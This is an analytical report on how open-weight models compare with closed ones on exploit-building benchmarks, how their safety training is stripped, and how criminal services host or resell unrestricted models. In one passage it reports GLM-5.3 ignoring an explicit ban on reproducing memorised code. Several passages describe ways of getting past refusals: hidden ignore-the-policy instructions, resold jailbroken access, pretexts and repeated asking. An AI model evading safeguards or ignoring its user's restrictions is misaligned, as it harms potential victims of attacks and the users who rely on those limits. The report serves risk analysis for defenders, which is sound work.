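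The AI security company Irregular has a separate set of simulated attacks, and the results show a similar lag. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on them at the end of 2025. Closed models began to succeed in early 2026. The first was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about seven months before Kimi K3, which became the first open-weight model with a verified success. GLM-5.2 never succeeded, but in October GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

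"At least once" is a generous standard, since a model could meet it while failing most of the time. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). But an attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught doesn't need a high success rate. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

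### From a flaw to a working exploit

In July, AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Two months later, that question had been answered at least for exploits, which are code or data that use a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never intended.

A CAISI assessment published on September 17 called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues in an Anthropic report twelve days later. Anthropic had run GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent,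 a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic's second test had 100 tasks based on flaws in a range of open-source projects. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An open-weight model had therefore nearly caught up in building exploits with a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

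CAISI and Anthropic report quite different scores on ExploitBench, mainly because they count different things. The benchmark defines 16 stages of progress, from triggering the faulty code to running any command on the target. CAISI reports the share of all stages that a model reached across the 41 flaws, so a half-finished exploit earns partial credit. Anthropic counts only complete exploits.

| Model | Source | Share of stages reached | Complete exploits |
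|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | The Decoder | 62% | 21 of 41 flaws |
| Mythos Preview | CAISI | 57% | |
| Mythos Preview | Vonk, on Anthropic's test | | 56 of 410 attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | Baptista and Chen, on Z.ai's test | 54% | |
| GLM-5.3 | Vonk, on Anthropic's test | | 50 of 410 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | The Decoder | 34% | 2 of 41 flaws |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | 32% | 0 of 41 flaws |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI / CAISI | 24% | |

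Kimi K3's results depend heavily on whether a test gives partial credit or counts only complete exploits. The model reached almost a third of the stages but never built a complete exploit, whereas the most capable models built one for about 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Partial credit is better for tracking progress because it shows when a model is approaching a threshold. A count of complete exploits is a better measure of what a novice would get, because novices can't finish a half-built exploit, though experts sometimes can.

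Mythos Preview built complete exploits for half of the flaws in the results described by The Decoder, a news site about AI, but in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts. The first figure would naturally be higher if it counts a flaw as solved once any attempt succeeds, but the difference in scoring doesn't explain the whole gap. The testers may also have allowed different numbers of tokens, and the model received occasional hints in the runs behind The Decoder's figure. Comparisons within one tester's results are therefore much safer than comparisons between testers.

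GLM-5.3 performed much better than GLM-5.2 in testing. Its score on Z.ai's own test is more than double the 21% to 24% that government testers gave GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found, on October 30, that GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits had more than doubled, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Building these exploits took little human effort. Vonk describes how an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, and spent less than an hour on the task personally. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. But the researcher was a specialist who could choose a sensible target and tell whether the result was real, and a novice might not know what to ask for.

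GLM-5.3-Flash's attack on Chrome also cost only $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026). Most attempts fail, so the cost of a working exploit should include the failed attempts. If Flash succeeded as rarely as GLM-5.3 did on ExploitBench, about one attempt in eight, and failed attempts cost the same, each working exploit would cost around $170, still far less than a specialist would charge.

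Memorised code may account for some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It gave the model an early clue in some runs and only supported a finding the model had already made in others. The model repeatedly wrote out memorised code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too.

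Memorised code is no help with software that a company wrote for itself and never published, so the model may do worse there than it did in the test. But much of the software that companies run is open source, and there the memorised code is as useful to an attacker as it was in the test. A model that ignores restrictions is also a risk to its user, who may have told it to avoid something that would set off an alarm.

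### How much a better harness would help

If open-weight models fall short mainly because they lose track of long tasks, better harnesses could remove much of the gap without a new model. Irregular gives some support for this, attributing the remaining gap less to basic security knowledge than to the reliability and efficiency needed to keep a long operation coherent, recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a verified result.

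By Z.ai's own scores, its open-weight model GLM-5.3 had also caught up with the restricted Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in finding flaws in code, but not in the longer work that follows. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw into an attack, Mythos 5 led by 78.0% to 54.4%.

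The same model can also score very differently in different set-ups. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30 of ExploitBench's 16 stages (27%) working alone in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 5.51 (34%) with occasional human hints. CAISI, which used an automatic version of the hints, recorded 40.7%, or about 6.5 stages. The 14-point spread between the lowest and highest scores is about three quarters of the gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 in CAISI's results. Some of the spread is probably not due to the harness, since CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with its external safeguards switched off.

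CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores for the same models. It thinks this is probably due to differences in instructions, the software around the model and token limits.

Mythos Preview gained much less from hints than GPT-5.5 did, going from 9.55 stages to 9.90. Apparently a harness helps a weaker model more than a strong one, which would favour open-weight models. But even with hints, GPT-5.5 built complete exploits for only two flaws, compared with 21 for Mythos Preview, so the support helped it get through more stages but rarely to a complete exploit.

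The government tests are a further reason for doubt. AISI and CAISI presumably ran open and closed models in much the same harness, so a poor harness wouldn't explain why Kimi K3 completed 11.5 fewer steps than the leading American models. A harness designed around Kimi K3's weaknesses might narrow the gap, but the developers of closed models are improving their harnesses too.

A good harness can therefore probably make up the difference between models of similar strength, or a few months of progress, but it is unlikely to make GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos Preview. For potential victims, though, what open models can do matters more than how far they trail closed ones. Every improvement in free harnesses makes open models more capable, even those released long before.

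### Whether a stripped copy would do as well

Most of these results come from models with their refusals intact. CAISI states that it did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and Irregular used the official release of GLM-5.3. But refusals made almost no difference to the scores. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mainly those in reverse engineering, and the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

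Removing the safety training would therefore have improved a model's results little in these tests, and might have worsened them. An agent has to get many steps right in a row, and in Young's experiments removal occasionally damaged multi-step arithmetic. If removal lowered a model's success rate per step from 99% to 98%, the change would probably not show up on a multiple-choice test, but the chance of completing a 32-step task would fall from 72% to 52%.

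According to Vonk, the checks on the copy of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic stripped of its safety training covered refusals and science questions, which don't involve a long task with tools. The official version's scores are probably a good guide to a carefully stripped model, but they are more likely to be too high for a copy that a hobbyist made in an evening and never tested.

Testers could measure the difference by running the original and the stripped copy in the same harness on the same simulated network. They would need about 90 runs of each version, rather than the ten AISI used, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 72% to 52%. AISI estimated that a run of GLM-5.2 cost $46, so the comparison would cost roughly $8,000.

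## Services that host unrestricted models for paying users

The operator of a hosted service rents or buys the hardware, removes a model's safety training or finds a copy with it already removed, and charges customers by the month or by the token. One competent person can therefore overcome most of the practical obstacles for every subscriber.

The number of subscribers an operator needs to cover GPU rental depends on the size of the model. At the October 2026 transaction price, eight H100s, which can hold a 4-bit GLM-5.3, rent for about $15,800 a month. That requires 790 subscribers at $20 a month, or 210 at $75. Running Kimi K3 on 24 H100s would require three times as many subscribers. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 4 bits and fits on one H100, which rents for about $2,000 a month, so 100 subscribers at $20 or 27 at $75 would be enough.

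If 790 customers each asked 200 questions a month and got answers of 1,000 tokens, one efficiently shared server could generate a month's answers in about 32 hours. Finding that many customers is harder, especially for an operator who can't advertise openly.

### Companies that operate openly

Some hosts are registered businesses. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to 144 models, including well-known closed ones and several advertised as uncensored. The company commissioned a version of a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral with the safety training removed, and reports that this version refuses only 2.2% of requests. Its uncensored text models cost between a seventh and a little over a third of what Z.ai charges for input to GLM-5.3. A 24-billion-parameter model would run on a gaming GPU, so customers who own one pay mainly for convenience.

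Other people have published 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model, and 77 projects on GitHub use either the model or the company's service. At least one of these is a clone of a notorious criminal chatbot. A legal host can therefore end up supplying a criminal service without dealing with that service's customers.

A newer company offers models much closer to the best open-weight ones. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the startup began selling access to models whose safety training had been removed, including a version of GLM-5.3. The company also offers audit logs and lets business customers set their own rules for what the model may output.

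The article, from a small news site, is weak evidence of how well the service works. It says independent testing showed the service removing the safety training from major models in under ten minutes, but the tests it describes took place in May, four months before the launch, and covered removal tools in general. It also says the company's own models produced password-stealing code and instructions for growing pathogens, but it doesn't name the testers. Still, the service's existence and price are easier to check than its quality, and neither is technically implausible.

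### Open models behind criminal services

In August 2026, the security company Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for a subscription service that promised answers "without moral or ethical restrictions". *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude jailbreaks* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and suspects, with low confidence, that the service runs a model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family.

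Sophos used the cheapest plan to request a simple program that gives an outsider control of a computer, and received the code with an explanation in Russian of how such a program works. Sophos didn't run the code, so the test shows that the service complies but not that its answers are good. The seller also quoted different prices on the forum and on its own website.

Sophos considers a service like this more stable than one that depends on jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt to get round a model's refusals. A company can fix its closed model so that a jailbreak stops working, but it can't change an open model on somebody else's machine. Any service that hosts its own model has this advantage. It is much less certain that this service hosts its own, because Sophos has little confidence in its identification.

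An operator may not need a model whose safety training has been removed. In SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*, the security company Cato Networks describes a service that used several ordinary open models. Its operators gave the models a hidden instruction, about 1,000 tokens long, to ignore content policies. This is less work than editing weights, and the developer of an open-weight model can't stop either method.

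### Resold access to commercial models

Many criminal services that claim to have their own model pass customers' questions to a commercial one. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examines a service that denied being a jailbreak of another company's model. ThreatDown, a security company, found that the service had no model at all. The service sent most requests to xAI's Grok, with an instruction to ignore the safety rules, and sold the answers as its own. It also used some open-weight models, but rented access to those too.

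SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the link to Grok as well supported because the website's code names xAI and the chatbot, when asked, identified itself as Grok. The chatbot's answer is weaker evidence than it seems because models often misidentify themselves, and this one called itself Grok 4 while the code listed versions of Grok 3. Still, the answer and the code agree on the company, which matters more than the version. The code also names Anthropic's Claude, but SecureWorld notes that nothing else confirms this and that the code doesn't show how the seller got access.

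ThreatDown warns that criminals can now get frontier abilities for $12.99 a month. That is the cheapest plan, and it includes about 200 messages, which is plenty for someone who wants help with scam emails. But an agent can call a model hundreds of times during one task. If each call counts as a message, the cheapest plan might run out before the agent finishes one long task, and the most expensive plan, with about 1,800 messages, would cover only a few.

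The seller's own statistics don't suggest a thriving business. It claimed over 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At ten cents a message, those messages would have brought in $1,840. Subscriptions may have earned it more. Nobody has verified the numbers, but a seller has little reason to understate them.

In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho of TrendAI, a research group at the security company Trend Micro, examined a seller that claimed to run an uncensored model on its own machines. The evidence suggested that the seller was instead using commercial models from companies such as Google. At the end of 2025, they saw no criminal service using dedicated criminal infrastructure to run a model it had built.

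| What the customer buys | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored text models from an openly run company | $0.20–0.50 per million input tokens | 10a Labs |
| Stripped models, including GLM-5.3, from an openly run company | From $20 a month | Mills |
| A forum-sold service, possibly using an open-weight model | $22–75 a month | Markovic |
| Resold access to Grok | $13–99 a month | ThreatDown |
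| Resold commercial models, advertised as locally hosted | $300 a month | Ciancaglini and Sancho |

Most of these services cost no more than ordinary chatbot subscriptions, so price alone deters hardly anyone who could make money from the answers.

### Why sellers accept the risk of a cut-off

Ciancaglini and Sancho found that sellers still supplied uncensored answers mainly through closed models, even though they could lose access at any moment. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more recent example, a Russian-speaking seller who built a commercial hacking tool on Claude. If hosting a model without safety training were free and worked just as well, sellers would have little reason to take that risk.

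Quality was part of the reason. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no downloadable uncensored model was as powerful as the commercial model behind the $300 service. GLM-5.3, released later, nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, so quality should matter less to sellers now.

Cost matters too, because a reseller pays for a model only when a customer uses it, while someone who hosts a model pays rent every day. *Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) examined 14 underground services from 2023 and traced the income of the best known. That service's two cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in 84 payments over less than two months, or about $16,000 a month by the study's estimate. That would just about have rented the eight H100s that GLM-5.3 needs, leaving the seller nothing. The payments came from at most 84 customers, far fewer than the 210 to 790 needed at today's prices. The seller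 could have afforded a single H100 for a smaller model.

Resellers can also avoid paying for commercial models by using stolen API keys, which are passwords that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums used stolen keys. Sophos has also seen forum sellers offer keys and shared accounts for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

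The supply of stolen access is large. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed data stolen by malware from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and released on Telegram in August 2026. The data included thousands of unexpired login tokens for major technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that criminals at the cheap end of the market often rely on free tools and stolen accounts by default.

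Some developers use free access to commercial models to run their own software. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that do this, 93% of them created in 2026. The projects drew on 64 AI services, and of the 62 whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved. The study didn't look at what people asked the models, and many users probably just want to avoid paying, but criminal resellers can get the same kind of access.

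Reselling access to a hosted model makes sense when the access and the accounts lost to cut-offs cost less than renting hardware and losing customers because the self-hosted model is weaker. If the access is stolen or free, the seller's costs are so low that even a cheap GPU may not be worth renting. The popularity of resale is therefore good evidence that self-hosting still costs something, but not that it costs much.

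Some criminals use open models. The security company Cyberoo describes a dark-web discussion in which users combined several models, giving them different roles. They mentioned Claude and Gemini, as well as versions of GLM-5 and Qwen with their safety training removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a follow-up to the *Malla* study, traced uncensored models to hundreds of malicious applications. It also found criminals sharing techniques on underground forums, including ways to build cheap alternatives to the paid services. Subscription services are most likely to lose the customers who are skilled enough to follow this advice.

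Malware authors face a similar choice. Some malware asks a commercial model to write code after infecting a computer, and Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that the AI company can disable such malware by revoking its API key. Researchers at New York University built an experimental program that avoided this weakness by downloading an open-weight model instead, but each infection then required a download of about 11 GB, which a victim might well notice.

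### What customers risk

Some sellers take payment and never provide access, and buyers of an illegal service can't easily complain to a bank or the police. Lin and colleagues obtained two services as free samples and paid for ten more, but three of the ten purchases got them nothing. One of those three was from the seller whose income the researchers traced, so some of that seller's $28,325 may have come from people who never got access.

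Advertisements also stay online after the services they promote stop working. By March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings in the study were still online, but only four of the nine services that the researchers had obtained still worked. Counting advertisements would have greatly overstated the supply. The market has since matured, and Ciancaglini and Sancho think it has settled around a few established sellers, though Rapid7 still describes many offerings as short-lived or deceptive.

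Customers who do get access may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of commercial models, which people use to avoid high prices or regional restrictions. The resellers' answers often differed from those of the official services, and technical fingerprints indicated that some resellers had substituted a different model. These resellers don't cater to criminals, and those that do have even less reason to be honest. A novice is unlikely to notice a substitution.

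The operator can also store every question, whatever the advertisement promises, and Sophos couldn't verify the forum seller's privacy claims. Claremont Graduate University (2025) warned in a security notice that services promising anonymity often log everything, but it did not measure how often this happens. If the seller is secretly using a commercial model, the AI company also receives the questions. The company sees the seller's account rather than the customer's name, but the questions may reveal who the customer is.

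Cryptocurrency payments offer only partial anonymity. University researchers could trace payments to two addresses using public records, but couldn't identify the payers that way. An exchange that has checked a customer's identity, however, may be able to connect a payment to a name.

### How services disappear

A hosted service can fail without police intervention. Of the five services that had stopped working in the *Malla* study, three failed because OpenAI retired the models they used, and two disappeared when their websites shut down. A self-hosted copy of a model would have kept working in both cases.

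Deliberate shutdowns have become more ambitious. In September 2026 Microsoft used a US court order to take down EvilTokens, a service that helped criminals break into email accounts and search them for opportunities to commit fraud. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports that the service charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month. It used several AI models. OpenAI helped with the takedown, in which Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains. British police arrested two men accused of running the service, who are now on bail.

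The police suspected the men of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering, so the case didn't depend on any new law about AI. But customers had been able to use EvilTokens for seven months, since February, and Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes.

ThreatDown argues that services assembled from legitimate suppliers are hard to remove because each supplier sees only its own part. The hosting company sees traffic, the payment company sees a payment, and the AI company sees questions from an account. EvilTokens also relied on many suppliers, and dozens of companies cooperated to shut it down, so removal is evidently possible, though it may take too much work to repeat for every small seller. Microsoft says the EvilTokens shutdown was its first such action against what it calls an end-to-end AI crime service.

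Hosting companies that cater to criminals are also vulnerable to legal action. In January 2026 Microsoft disrupted RedVDS, which sold criminals subscriptions for $24 a month. According to Euronews' *Global police operation disrupts AI-powered cybercrime subscription behind $40 million losses* (2026), the operation combined lawsuits in the United States and Britain with server seizures by German and other European authorities. The seizures were possible because the servers were in countries willing to act.

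### A frontier-scale model in a permissive country

An operator could try to avoid such action by serving a stripped GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 from a country whose authorities won't intervene. The model would be easy to obtain, since stripped copies of GLM-5.3 are already online. But the operator would also need eight to 24 H100s or their equivalent, either rented from a company that ignores complaints or bought and brought into the country.

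A service based in a country with a permissive government would still need customers elsewhere to find it and pay for it. The government can protect the operator from arrest and the machines from seizure, but it doesn't control foreign domain registries, messaging apps or cryptocurrency exchanges. Courts and companies can keep cutting off the service's access to these, as they did with EvilTokens. The service could return under new names, but with each disruption it would lose some of the several hundred subscribers it needs.

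A service could survive with very few paying customers if a government or a rich criminal group paid for the machines. That sponsor might already want the model for its own operations and let others use the spare capacity.

No publicly documented case appears to combine a frontier-scale stripped model, criminal customers and a government that protects the operator. The closest criminal example is the forum service that Sophos found, but the model it claims to use is about a sixth the size of GLM-5.3, and that claim is unverified. Rapid7 mentions expensive services whose operators claim to host their own models, but the $300 service shows that such claims can be unreliable.

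An operator may not need to be based in a permissive country. The startup that Mills describes openly sells access to a GLM-5.3 stripped of its safety training, so for $20 a month a customer can apparently use a model of this size without refusals. The company could still record requests, report customers or close their accounts, and a court could order it to hand over its logs. Someone planning a serious crime would have to weigh that risk against the cost of renting a server to run the model themselves.

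## Which actors the frictions deter

People who want harmful help can choose among several sources, and a friction deters them from a stripped model only if it makes that model a worse choice than another source or than giving up. One way to compare the choices is to estimate what a success costs with each:

expected cost per success = (compute cost + hours of labour × value of an hour) ÷ chance of success

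The compute cost and hours are for a single attempt. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by that chance.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each attempt costs $170, made up of $50 of computing and two hours of a person's time at $60 an hour. With a model that succeeds 12% of the time, a success takes about eight attempts on average and costs about $1,417, while with one that succeeds 40% of the time, it takes an average of two and a half attempts and costs $425.

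### When the success rate matters more than the rent

Free computing would lower the weaker model's cost per success to only $1,000, because most of the $170 cost of each attempt is labour. Raising its chance of success from 12% to 17% would save just as much. The stronger model would remain cheaper until its computing cost rose almost ninefold, to about $447 an attempt.

Damage from refusal removal lowers a model's chance of success. If a bad edit cut an agent's chance of finishing a long task from 72% to 52%, as in the example of the 32-step attack, each success would cost 38% more at any hardware price.

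GPU rent matters more when an agent works almost alone. If an attempt takes $50 of computing and five minutes of human attention worth $5, halving the rent saves nearly as much as doubling the success rate. People who run automated attacks on thousands of targets therefore have good reason to look for cheap GPUs or stolen access.

A person may also need more money in hand than the average cost of a success. For about a 90% chance of at least one success, they would need 18 attempts with the weaker model, costing $3,060 in total, or five with the stronger one, costing $850. An individual may run out of money or patience before succeeding, while an organisation that makes hundreds of attempts can expect to pay close to the average for each success.

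### Detection and unnoticed failure

The formula omits the fear of getting caught. This can be included by adding to the cost of each attempt the extra risk of exposure multiplied by what the person would pay to avoid being exposed. Suppose the stronger model is closed and its provider keeps logs, while the weaker one is a stripped model on the person's own machine. The closed model stays cheaper until the added cost reaches about $397 an attempt. For someone who would pay $500,000 to stay out of prison, that happens when the extra risk is about one in 1,260 per attempt. A careful criminal with much to lose may therefore accept a far worse model, while someone who has a stolen account, or whose local police won't act, has less reason to.

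The formula also holds only if users can tell when they have succeeded. Suppose that acting on an answer costs another $5,000 in materials and time. An expert who can spot a bad answer by reading it spends the $5,000 only once, so a success with the weaker model costs about $6,417. A novice who can't tell has to act on every answer, and pays about $43,083 per success with the weaker model and $12,925 with the stronger one. In this example, an expert with the weaker model spends about half as much as a novice with the stronger one.

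Unnoticed failure appears to be common. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a November report in which Google's threat analysts complain of a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". The people who circulate these exploits either can't tell that they fail or don't care.

### Five kinds of actor

The evidence for the judgments in this table is uneven, and weakest for terrorist organisations.

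| Actor | Friction that matters most | Cheaper alternative | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled individual | Judging the answer and acting on it | An ordinary chatbot or a cheap hosted service | Trials with novices and surveys of applications |
| Technically able individual | Hosting a large model for one person | An official open-weight model on a shared service | Forum discussions and one exposed server |
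| Organised criminal group | Little, but the model has to beat stolen access | Stolen or resold access to closed models | Government warnings and threat reports |
| Terrorist organisation | Practical skill, for complex physical attacks | Ordinary models and familiar methods | One pilot benchmark and a count of incidents |
| State | Almost none | Its own specialists and disposable commercial accounts | Threat reports, mostly about closed models |

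### Individuals

Price hardly deters an unskilled individual, who can use a small stripped model on a laptop or a cheap hosted service. The difficulty lies in acting on the model's answers. In the trials with novices, most people failed at the hardest tasks with or without AI. If the chance of success is close to zero, even someone with a cheap model would usually have to spend a lot on repeated attempts to succeed once. But frictions offer little protection against sexual images or scam messages, because the output itself does the harm.

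*Consiglieres in the Shadow* is the most detailed study of what people do with models that lack safeguards. Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models by June 2024. Installing them all on one machine would have taken more than 13 years, at ten minutes or more each, so the researchers inferred from public descriptions which models would comply with harmful requests. A model's page often names its parent model and its training data. A model trained on a collection of harmful answers, for example, will probably give harmful answers too, even if its page doesn't say so.

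The team mapped such relationships among 17,104 models and the associated data sets. It started with 1,218 models known to lack safeguards and 171 data sets labelled censored or uncensored. A machine-learning program then extended the labels across the map and identified 11,598 models without safeguards. The researchers checked a random sample of 84 and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%.

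The total covers both stripped models and models that never had safeguards to remove. One of the latter, an early 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, had over 19 million downloads. Most of those downloads presumably came from ordinary developers, and one person can download a model many times. Download counts therefore don't measure how many people misuse stripped models.

The applications are better evidence. The team found 188 web applications through seven directories of AI tools, and 52 of them used a model without safeguards, as did another 229 applications on GitHub. Many offered unrestricted chat or erotic role-play, some of it involving child sexual abuse, and some offered help with hacking or malicious code. One service reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. If only a tenth paid, the service would take in about $28,000 a month. It could rent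 a server with eight H100s at the October 2026 price and have $12,000 left. A service that sells sexual content can evidently afford hosting that a small hacking service would struggle to pay for.

The team also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced users coached newcomers in setting up the models. Such coaching lowers the skill needed to run a model, but it doesn't teach newcomers to judge the model's answers.

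A technically able individual can set up a model without coaching and can often recognise a bad answer. The larger problem is the cost of renting a server for one user. The official version of an open-weight model on a shared service is cheaper, and it rarely refuses hacking tasks that look like ordinary security work. A private copy without safety training mainly suits someone who worries about the provider's logs.

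Forum discussions support this. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), published about a week after GLM-5.2's release in June, cites Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who said hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round the model's refusals. Screenshots showed that a very simple pretext could be enough. People who can do that have little need for a copy with its safety training removed. Baker added that much of the AI-written malware in circulation wasn't very good, and that the skill needed to use AI at scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so".

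Some operators have the skill. The Google report that Markovic describes includes an exposed server holding a system of several agents that could, without human involvement, turn a newly released software patch into a working attack on the flaw the patch fixed. A configuration file contained notes in Russian, and judging by the victims, the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

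The system was connected to both frontier models and local ones. One note labelled a set of API keys as intended for automatic exploitation, so the operator relied at least partly on models hosted by someone else. It is unclear from Markovic's account whether one person or a group ran the system, or whether anyone had removed the local models' safety training. But this is a documented case of an attacker combining hosted and local models, as one would expect if each has an advantage the other lacks.

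### Organised criminal groups

Hardware and skill requirements are unlikely to stop an organised group, which can hire people to run a server and has enough work to keep the server busy. The group has to decide whether it would make more money with a stripped model, which no provider can cut off during a campaign, or with stolen or resold access to a closed one.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given the clearest official statement that attackers use open models. The agency has seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

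The quoted phrase doesn't give separate numbers for attackers who chose open models and those who went to resellers. It also doesn't mention models stripped of their safety training, and an attacker could use an unmodified open model through a hosted service. The statement is therefore good evidence that open models have become useful to criminals, but much weaker evidence that criminals need to strip them.

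*CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's description of the incidents, in which agents probed many organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession, taking some services offline and giving attackers a foothold in others. The agents let people attack faster, more persistently and more cheaply, though the weaknesses were all familiar and the agents' tools offered nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. In the formula, this means fewer hours of labour per attempt, which made even attacks with a low chance of success worth trying.

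The frameworks are harnesses that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences, and anyone can download them. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on November 13 that attackers had been using one of them since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Criminals who use a ready-made framework don't have to build a harness, so their main decision is which model to use.

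These tools may also be narrowing the gap between organised groups and able individuals. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from September. "Nation-state-level" probably overstates the incidents in the NCSC's account, since the attackers exploited known weaknesses that an attentive organisation could have fixed in advance.

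### Terrorist organisations

The friction that matters to a terrorist organisation depends on the task. Such a group doesn't need a special model to write propaganda or plan travel, but building a complex weapon takes practical skill that no model supplies.

In a 2026 pilot benchmark, counter-terrorism specialists graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight. Each prompt was a single message asking for something useful to a terrorist, with no attempt to get round a refusal. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began with a refusal or warning but then gave the content. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return.

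Two models in the sample that had been stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole sample, models complied 17% of the time when the prompt stated a harmful purpose and 42% when it claimed to be for research. Removing safety training therefore matters most to people who are open about a harmful purpose. For people willing to lie, it roughly doubles compliance. They can get some of that gain by asking again, but on a monitored service each repeated request raises their risk of exposure.

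Refusals also varied with the subject. The models declined about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about planning, autonomous operations and avoiding detection. Terrorist organisations spend much more of their time on such planning than on weapons, so for most of their work an ordinary model is an easier alternative to one whose safety training has been removed.

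The same specialists keep a record of real incidents. By mid-2026 it contained more than 30 plots or attacks in which people had used AI for operational help, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that violent people use AI, but not how many of the deaths would have happened without it. The totals also don't separate stripped models from ordinary chatbots.

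Sceptics reply that terrorists have always preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get, and that AI mostly makes their existing work more efficient. The specialists behind the pilot accept most of this but draw the opposite conclusion, because a stripped model on a private machine now has those qualities and also leaves no account or log. They are right about small models, but a frontier-scale model still needs a rented server, a payment and someone able to run it. An organisation could manage this more easily than a lone sympathiser.

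The lone sympathiser, however, may not need a large model. The specialists worry most about people who radicalise themselves online. A model that never objects may give them encouragement as well as information. A small model on a laptop can provide both, so the frictions in hardware, skill and tooling do not prevent this use.

### States

A state can afford to run any open-weight model, remove its safety training and build a harness for it. It can also train its own models or employ human specialists, so the frictions make little difference to what it can do. Even so, groups that work for states have often used other people's models.

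According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the Russia-linked group APT28 used malware called PROMPTSTEAL, or LameHug, in 2025 to send requests to open models hosted on Hugging Face. The models returned commands for collecting files and system information from the victim's computer. Larsen confirms in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that the group used the malware in live operations.

APT28 did not run the model itself and apparently did not need one with its safety training removed. System administrators routinely use commands that list and copy files, so a model is unlikely to refuse to write them. The state-backed group evidently accepted the risk that the model's host would discover its activity.

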